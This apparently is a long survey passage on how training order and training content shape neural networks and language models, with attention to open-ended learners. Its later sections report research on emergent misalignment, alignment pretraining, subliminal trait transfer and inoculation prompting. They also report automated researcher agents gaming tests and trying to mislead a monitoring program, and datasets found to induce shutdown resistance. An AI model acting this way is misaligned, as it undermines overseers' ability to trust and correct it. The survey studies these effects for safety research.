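Saglietti and colleagues restored the influence of the earlier lessons by adding a penalty for moving away from the earlier solution $w_1$. In the one-weight example, the network would then minimise

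$$(w-3)^2 + \gamma\,(w-w_1)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{3+\gamma w_1}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a learner whose early lessons ended at 1 finishes at 2, and one whose early lessons ended at −5 finishes at −1. In the full model, such a tie to the easy examples could greatly improve accuracy on new examples, but it would preserve a bad early lesson as strongly as a good one.

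This model covers only a one-layer network, but it explains how easy-first order could help in one experiment and do nothing in another, depending on whether the learner sees its data once or many times. It also suggests that an open-ended learner that trains to convergence on its own artefacts may lose the good behaviour it learned first, unless something preserves it.

### Ordering text for language models

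Language models usually see most of their text only once, so the theoretical model predicts that order affects how fast they learn. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens and report that easy-first orders matched the performance of random order in 18–45% fewer steps. Using an easy-first order only as a warm-up before random sampling improved results by up to 3.5%. Of the effects of order, the effect on speed has the most support, since it appears in image classifiers, language models and the theory.

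Elgaar and Amiri (2026) studied much longer runs in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or in one of three orders based on vocabulary: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They also trained models with 1 billion weights in two of these orders. All models of the same size saw the same passages.

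The smallest models went through the same phases of training under every order, but the length of each phase varied. With random order, the models with up to 160 million weights became unstable late in training, and their predictions began to get worse. The vocabulary-based orders mostly prevented this. Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage in accuracy. At 410 million weights and above, the differences between orders were small.

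Larger models may need less help from a curriculum. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), a theoretical study of two-layer networks, concludes that networks with many spare units gain less from one because some of their units are likely to start close to a good solution.

Order had larger effects on some individual abilities. Across the models with up to 410 million weights, the verb order raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, while the word-frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most three" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri point out that sorting by vocabulary also affects how early in training different kinds of text appear. The word-frequency order, for example, put a lot of programming code early and ordinary web pages late. These results show that order can change what a small model is good at, but they don't show that the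 difficulty of the text causes the change.

### The learning rate can cancel a curriculum

Each training step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate. In the simplest case, the weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$ become

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the direction and size of the change that the current examples call for. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, so that random differences between examples don't keep pushing the weights around.

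Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, noticed that this conflicts with saving the best text for last. In their standard setup, the learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001. By the simple formula, a final example would then move the weights only 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or in order of rising quality. These were the average scores on eight benchmarks:

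| Learning rate | Random order | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with the last six saved models averaged | 49.9 | 51.0 |

Averaging the last few saved versions of the model reduces noise without shrinking the updates, so the best text keeps its full influence. But the best ordered run beat the best random one by only 0.4 points, which is within the half-point spread among three seeds of another model in the previous section. The gains were larger when Luo and colleagues used a mixture of ordinary and high-quality text. With a constant learning rate and averaging, ordering both parts raised the score from 47.7 to 48.7, and their best combination of methods beat the standard recipe by about 1.7 points.

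How the learning rate changes during training can reverse which order of data works best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs with models of 630 million and about 3 billion weights. In one set, the smaller model had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 2.1 billion were mathematics. The researchers varied only the timing of the mathematics. Introducing it early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but putting it all at the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high until well after the mathematics began and reducing it only near the end, a pattern that held in all 19 comparisons.

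The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding more curated text in the last tenth of training improved scores when the learning rate fell only at the end, but slightly lowered them when it fell gradually throughout. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the best point in training to use high-quality text can be well before the end, and that developers can predict this point from the training settings.

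Training order can improve a model's final ability, but the gains have mostly been a point or two, and a designer has to retest a curriculum before using it in a different training setup. Schedules that save the best material for the final tenth of training also depend on knowing when training will end, and an open-ended run has no planned end.

### Early damage that lasts

Kittens that cannot see through one eye during a critical period early in life have lasting problems with that eye, while adult cats recover. In work published in 2019, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for a similar period in neural networks. They trained networks on blurred photographs for varying lengths of time, then always gave them 160 passes through clear ones.

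The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but the damage was permanent if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes. The final error rose from about 6% without blur to more than 18% when the blur lasted 140 passes. The researchers also applied a deficit of fixed length at different times and found that it did the most harm early in training. The Bucharest study could not separate the effects of timing and duration in this way.

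The kind of deficit mattered too. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels during the early passes caused no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues think that blur is worse because it removes fine detail, so the network never develops the basic features that later learning builds on. Blurring changes the content of the images as well as the order of training, so the experiment does not test order alone. But it is good evidence that a network's early experience can limit its final ability even after a lot of normal training.

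Later work suggests that such damage doesn't always occur and can sometimes be repaired. In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that networks trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new images than networks trained on the whole dataset from the start. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second stage largely prevented this. They did not test the method on damage from blurred images, but their result suggests that changing the weights directly can sometimes repair damage that further training can't.

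Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2024) looked for a critical period in language models by delaying their exposure to a second language. Unlike people, the models had no more difficulty learning the second language when it came later. The researchers could produce something like a critical period by adding, partway through training, a penalty that kept the weights close to their earlier values, much like the tie in Saglietti and colleagues' model. A designer could therefore make early lessons more durable, but this would make the learner worse at learning new things, which is the purpose of an open-ended system.

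### Which of several solutions

Most neural networks have more than one good solution. In a one-weight example, the loss $(w^2-1)^2$ is zero at both 1 and −1. Training in small steps will take the weight to 1 if early lessons leave it at 0.3, and to −1 if they leave it at −0.3. The early lessons don't affect the final loss, but they determine which solution the learner reaches. If the two solutions behave differently in new situations, a designer may care more about which one the learner reaches than about the loss.

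Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) investigated when during training a network settles into one solution. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and trained both on the same images in different random orders. They then averaged the weights of the two finished networks. If the averaged network works well, the copies probably ended up in the same region of good solutions. Poor performance suggests that they ended up in separate regions. The averaged network worked badly when the copies were made at the start of training. It worked well when they were made after about 3% of training for a small network, and after about 20% for a larger network on a harder dataset.

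This test resembles the forking experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for open-ended search. It suggests that order most affects which solution a network reaches very early in training, just as the first few draws matter most in a Pólya urn. The test may exaggerate the differences between networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units arranged differently, and averaging their weights would still give a bad result.

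There is good evidence that training order can affect which solution a network reaches, but very little that anyone can use it to choose a solution in advance. With the 100 copies of BERT in the previous section, nobody knew beforehand which data order or starting weights would lead to which behaviour. Elgaar and Amiri's grammar results come closer to control, since a designer who wanted better performance on one kind of question could choose the verb order again. But they found these effects by testing the finished models, and the benefit for that kind of question was gone at 410 million weights.

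### Curricula that adapt to the learner

A fixed training order doesn't change if the learner progresses faster or slower than expected. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) compared four ways of ordering examples of written-out reasoning to train a language model. An automatic curriculum that adjusted to the model's progress worked best, followed by easy-first, random and hard-first order. But even the automatic curriculum used examples from existing problems, whereas an open-ended learner needs new ones.

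Unsupervised environment design generates training curricula for reinforcement learning. The designer writes a program that can build many environments, such as mazes with different walls, and a teaching algorithm chooses which to build next. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) develops several versions meant to keep the environments at the limit of what the learner can do.

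A teacher that simply tried to make the learner fail would build mazes with no exit. Regret avoids this problem. It is the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the score the learner actually gets. For a learner with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) in environment $\theta$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V$ is the average total reward. An impossible maze has no regret because nobody could do better, and neither does a maze that the learner has already mastered. A teacher that looks for high regret will therefore choose environments that are solvable but that the learner hasn't yet solved.

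Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road over a bridge or a longer road that avoids it. The bridge may be down, and the robot has to choose a road before it can see the bridge.

| Environment | Score, short road | Score, long road | Regret, short road | Regret, long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge intact | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Bridge down | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the robot always takes the short road, its worst regret is 6, and if it always takes the long road, its worst regret is 4. It can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the short road with probability $p$, its average regret is $4(1-p)$ when the bridge is intact and $6p$ when it is down. Both equal 2.4 at $p = 0.4$. Any other $p$ increases one of them, so this policy, called the minimax regret policy, has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

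A teacher and a learner can find this policy by competing. The teacher's reward is the learner's regret, which the learner tries to reduce. If they reach a point where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the learner has the minimax regret policy. In this example, the teacher then shows an intact bridge 60% of the time.

### What the guarantee covers

The robot is now sure to average within 2.4 points of the best possible score, whether or not the bridge is down. The guarantee applies only to environments that the designer's program can build. It does not apply if the long road floods, because the program has no option for flooding.

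It also assumes that the competition settles. If the robot and the teacher each switch to the best reply to the other's last move, they will cycle. The robot takes the short road, the teacher breaks the bridge, the robot switches to the long road, and the teacher repairs the bridge. Neural networks that train against each other may also fail to settle.

Calculating regret requires the best possible score, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the score of a second learner instead. If both learners fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, and the teacher is not rewarded for choosing that maze. Jiang also reports that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second learner. Picking the most challenging tracks from a random selection gave tracks that looked more like real racing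 circuits.

A policy that minimizes worst-case regret can also have a poor average score. If the bridge is down on only 1% of days, the minimax regret policy averages 7.56 points, while always taking the short road averages 9.9. The teacher showed the robot a broken bridge 40% of the time, so the training greatly overstated how often bridges break. Jiang discusses this kind of distortion and develops a method to correct it, which requires knowing how often each situation really occurs.

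The experimental results for final ability are encouraging, but less so than the guarantee might suggest. One of Jiang's methods replays the game levels from which the learner seems likely to learn most. Compared with choosing levels evenly, it significantly reduced the gap between training and test scores in 7 of 16 video games. These experiments are closer to open-ended learning than experiments with a fixed set of photographs or text, because the learner's progress determines which levels it plays next.

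Regret also gives the designer no control over differences that the reward doesn't measure. If two robots both take the short road 40% of the time, but one drives through people's gardens on the way, they have the same regret unless the reward penalizes driving through gardens.

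## Machine learning experiments that vary the content of training data

A designer who wants the delivery robot to stay out of people's gardens could add examples of careful driving to its training data. The robot might then become careful everywhere, or only on the streets in the examples. It might also learn something else that the examples have in common. Researchers have studied these possibilities mostly in language models. They remove, add or relabel some of the training text, train the model, and test its abilities and its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways.

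### Removing a dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to stop language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". This removed 8–9% of the documents. In a milder version of the filter, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

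A model could do fairly well on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filter caused no apparent loss of knowledge in subjects other than biology.

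The researchers then tried to undo the effect by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on encyclopaedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a harmful subject.

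But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is small. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text than paying for the computing.

The filter also fails if someone supplies the missing information. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract. The filter's dependence on missing information is a serious limit for open-ended learning, because a system that can search the web or run experiments may find the information on its own.

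### Facts and dispositions

Bieger and colleagues wanted to leave warfare out of a young AI's education, and the biology experiment suggests that developers can do this for a specific body of facts. Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on the unfiltered data.

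O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. The steps of a laboratory procedure appear in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them is unlikely to guess them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such knowledge. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results other researchers got when they filtered and added text about AI.

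### Adding stories about AI

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A language model trained on this text might learn to expect such behavior from an AI, and then behave that way itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it acts on aims that conflict with what its makers or users want.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models the same size as those in the biology experiment. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories. AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

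The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but not the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training:

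| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked in situations that the added documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. After training on documents about badly behaved AI, the model's rate of misaligned actions was close to the 50% expected by chance, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on the textbook questions. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. The random seed probably does not explain a drop of 36 points, but it might explain a rise of 6.

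All four models then received the same further training, which included about two million example conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on added text about well-behaved AI. The effect of the added text therefore lasted through the further training, although that training did not include the long reinforcement learning that developers now use.

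Some results were unexpected. After the later training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. A model trained on the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining also came close to the model trained on them throughout, at 15.2% compared with 13.2% after the later training, although it saw only about a tenth as many. The researchers say they lack clear explanations for much of this.

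A designer can therefore shift a model's choices a long way with a small amount of text, though this lowers the model's scores on tests of general ability by 2–4 points. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The added text also did not protect the models from the side effect of later training seen in the next experiments.

### Emergent misalignment

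In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before this training and gave them about 20% of the time afterward.

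Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect.

One explanation is that a base model can imitate many kinds of character, and training on flawed code makes a malicious one more probable. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives 99% of its probability to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful character hides a flaw in 1 of 100 programs, and the malicious one does so in half of them. After one flawed example, the malicious character's probability rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. The malicious character also gives bad advice about health and money, so the model's answers on those subjects get worse too. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters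 will write it, so the examples don't change either character's probability.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a similar explanation, but one of their own experiments shows how hard that explanation is to apply in advance. They fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, so someone screening the data for malicious content would have had no reason to reject them, but the model still became misaligned to some degree. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

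The size of the effect is also hard to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual misalignment rates depend heavily on a small set of questions and on the AI model that grades the answers. The grader may also misclassify confused answers as malicious. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so a developer who knows only that a dataset produces "10% misalignment" can't tell whether to expect flattery or sabotage.

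In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. The result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that in such training, content matters more for alignment than the schedule does.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

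A careful reader could have found the flaws in the insecure code. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to detect by reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before.

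In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from independently chosen weights. To see why a shared start might matter, suppose a model has only one weight, which affects both how much it likes cats and which numbers it writes. Training the teacher to like cats raises the weight from 1 to 1.2, which slightly changes its numbers. A student that also starts at 1 and learns to copy those numbers will end at 1.2 and like cats as much as the teacher does. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that produce those numbers may not affect how much it likes cats.

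The argument extends to models with many weights. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. The teacher's output on an input $x$ then changes by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by

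$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether the two changes point the same way, we multiply them together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If any of the teacher's outputs on those inputs changed, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. When the student starts from different weights, its $J(x)$ differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

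*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an experiment in which a small image network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher also has some extra outputs that play no part in this task. A student network with the same starting weights learns to copy those extra outputs, using only random noise as input. The student also learns something about recognising digits without being shown any.

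The argument fits the experiments with numbers less well, because the researchers often only told the teacher to love cats, without changing its weights. It applies to those cases only if the instruction acts like a small change in weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) mentions a proposal of this kind, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction and fine-tuning builds the same shift into the student.

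Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that base models can pass on a preference even when they differ in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. If the second result is correct, shared starting weights make transfer easier to explain but aren't necessary for it. Using a different model to generate training data would then be an unreliable safeguard.

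Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the original weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. In one setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% for the original model. However, *Subliminal Steering* cites later work in which the effect appeared at every size of LoRA addition after the researchers adjusted the other settings, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect doesn't require LoRA.

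Even a fragile effect matters for a system that trains on its own earlier outputs, because each new version is closely related to the one that produced its data. People could read those outputs, remove everything objectionable, and still miss a trait that the outputs carry.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If insecure code does less damage when someone has asked for it, as the control with the security class suggests, developers could add such a request to training data they can't clean. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They put a request for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the request out when they use the model.

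In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The researchers then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the unusual tastes. This sentence greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow task.

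Tan and colleagues think this works because the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The mathematics of next-token training makes this plausible. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the correct first token of an answer is a Spanish word, and the model gives it probability 0.01, or 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The instruction then reduces the push by a factor of about 20, from 0.99 to 0.05.

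Before training, developers can measure how strongly a sentence brings out a trait in the original model. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found in a small test that sentences that brought out the trait more strongly were better at preventing the model from learning it. Using such a sentence could also leave the model with less of the trait than it would have had without the bad examples.

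Tan and colleagues found that the sentence works only if it describes the unwanted behaviour. A similar sentence that mentioned code but not the flaws had no effect, and a sentence about malice worked better than one about being evil. They also report that some of the unwanted behaviour remains in the model and that other system prompts can bring it out. In one model, the sentence about Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, and they don't know why.

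The most serious limit for an open-ended system is that a developer must describe the behaviour. The description can be general, as the sentence about malice shows, but the developer still has to suspect that something is wrong with the data. A developer who had not already seen the result would have no reason to inoculate a model against malice before training it on opinions about recorder music.

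### Automated researchers that repair a model

If developers can't foresee side effects, they can test for them and train again. This closed-loop steering takes a lot of human time, so in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the work to AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and its data, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

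The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged general ability. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. Agents that worked on only one test did not produce improvements that carried over to others.

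In two runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The researchers also had an agent based on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea in each case. But the comparison favours the agents, because people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck, as with the 180 training schedules for image classifiers.

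A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

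Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their tests only approximate behaviour in real use, and that they didn't check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also need a test for each failure, so they can't repair one that nobody has noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is difficult to check, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe.

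### Predicting side effects before training

Researchers usually discovered the side effects in this section by testing models they had already trained. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, and that Anthropic found this out only after releasing the model.

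Ye and colleagues collected many such cases. One of their methods works like evolution. A program writes descriptions of datasets, generates about 150 examples from each, and fine-tunes a small model on them. It keeps the descriptions whose data produce a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, but look ordinary and have no obvious connection to that behaviour. It then makes small changes to these descriptions and repeats the process. Using this and three other methods, they found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. Many of the datasets also affected larger models and models from other companies. Some of the effects may be quite small, since a dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour clearly above its original rate.

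The researchers tested whether people could predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. Machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time. People would probably do better on ordinary data, because these datasets came from a search for surprising effects. But the search shows that reading the data is a poor safeguard against someone who wants to hide a side effect.

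Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder task. A forecaster gets a dataset, a model and a type of failure, and has to estimate the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase that failure. They collected more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers simply asked them for a probability.

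The researchers did better by dividing the problem into parts. An AI agent inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how often the model showed it before training. This method scored 0.80 on datasets and stronger models that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. The choice of dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or type of failure did, which supports the idea that training content strongly affects behaviour. However, many of the datasets contained deliberately bad examples, so their effects may have been easier to predict than those of a developer's ordinary data.

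With a score of 0.80, the forecaster still makes many errors. It was right about 70% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were increases, but only about 22% of cases in the original questions were increases. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then among 100 cases it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 increases, miss the other seven, and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 remaining cases. About six in ten of its warnings would therefore be false. When the researchers used the forecaster's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

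Other methods use the model's internal activity instead of asking another model to read the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal responses to a dataset and add the average to its processing while it answers test questions. This imitates some of the effect of training without changing any weights, and uses about a fifth of the computing that fine-tuning needs. They report that the method revealed unintended biases in three models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards.

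All of these methods need the training data, or at least a sample of it, to make a prediction. A developer who fine-tunes a model once on a fixed dataset has that data, but the designer of a system that will write or choose its own data starts with only the first batch. The designer could run a forecaster on every later batch and reject the suspicious ones, but that would be closed-loop steering, and the forecaster would have to keep working on data and models increasingly unlike those its makers had tested it on.

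## Open-ended AI systems in experiments and in use

Some research systems generate their own tasks, opponents or code, so their designers can't inspect the training data beforehand. These systems provide the most direct evidence about how much a designer's initial choices determine later behavior. But most run in small artificial worlds, and their developers have usually repeated each run only a few times.

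### How POET invents its own obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains simulated two-legged walkers and generates the courses they walk on. It started with one flat course and one walker whose neural network had random weights. A short list of numbers sets each course's features, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness. A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

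POET trains the walkers continually and carries out the other two steps at regular intervals:

1. It creates new courses by randomly changing the numbers of existing ones. A course can produce new ones only if its walker already scores at least 200 on it. POET tries that walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It favours courses unlike those it has already made. Once there are more than 20, it removes the oldest.
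2. It trains each walker on its own course. To do this, it tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's weights and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step can help in ways that are hard to plan. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then made a version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of this walker kept tripping until it learned to stand up. POET tried the standing walker on the flat course, where it did better than the crouching one and replaced it. After 3,000 rounds of training, the upright gait scored 349 on flat ground, compared with 309 for the crouch.

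Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without the third step. None of these runs solved a course in the hardest of three difficulty categories, while all three runs of the full system did.

### A planned route to the same courses

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from the start on difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, but this more direct method failed. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground or high stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 18, 40 and 14. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

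The researchers then tried a curriculum aimed at each target course. An algorithm started with flat ground and, at each stage, either kept each obstacle setting the same or moved it one step towards the target. The walker advanced to the next stage once it scored 200, and had as many training steps as POET had used to reach and solve the target course. This often worked for targets in the easiest category but failed for those in the two harder ones.

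In the machine teaching example, a teacher who knew the right threshold could teach it with two points. Here, the curriculum's target was also known exactly, but knowing it didn't show which skills the walker needed to learn first. A walker training for a course with wide gaps may first need to learn to stand up on a course with stumps.

The comparison favours POET, however, because every target was a course it had already solved. Nobody tested whether POET could reach a difficult course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee reaching a particular target. The planned curriculum also only made courses harder, so a less direct one might have done better. POET found solutions that the planned curriculum missed, but its designers had less control over which problems it solved.

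POET's designers still had coarse control over it. POET can only build courses from the obstacles on its list, so its walkers cannot learn unrelated skills such as swimming. All three runs solved courses in every difficulty category, though three runs are too few to show how much the results vary. The obstacle settings also have maximum values, so POET would eventually run out of substantially new courses.

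### Surprises that happened in every run

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the automatic curriculum came from competition between two teams playing hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps in OpenAI's simulated playground. The hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were hidden and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse, and neither team earned points for using objects.

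After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders soon responded by locking the ramps away before the search began. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock up all the boxes first.

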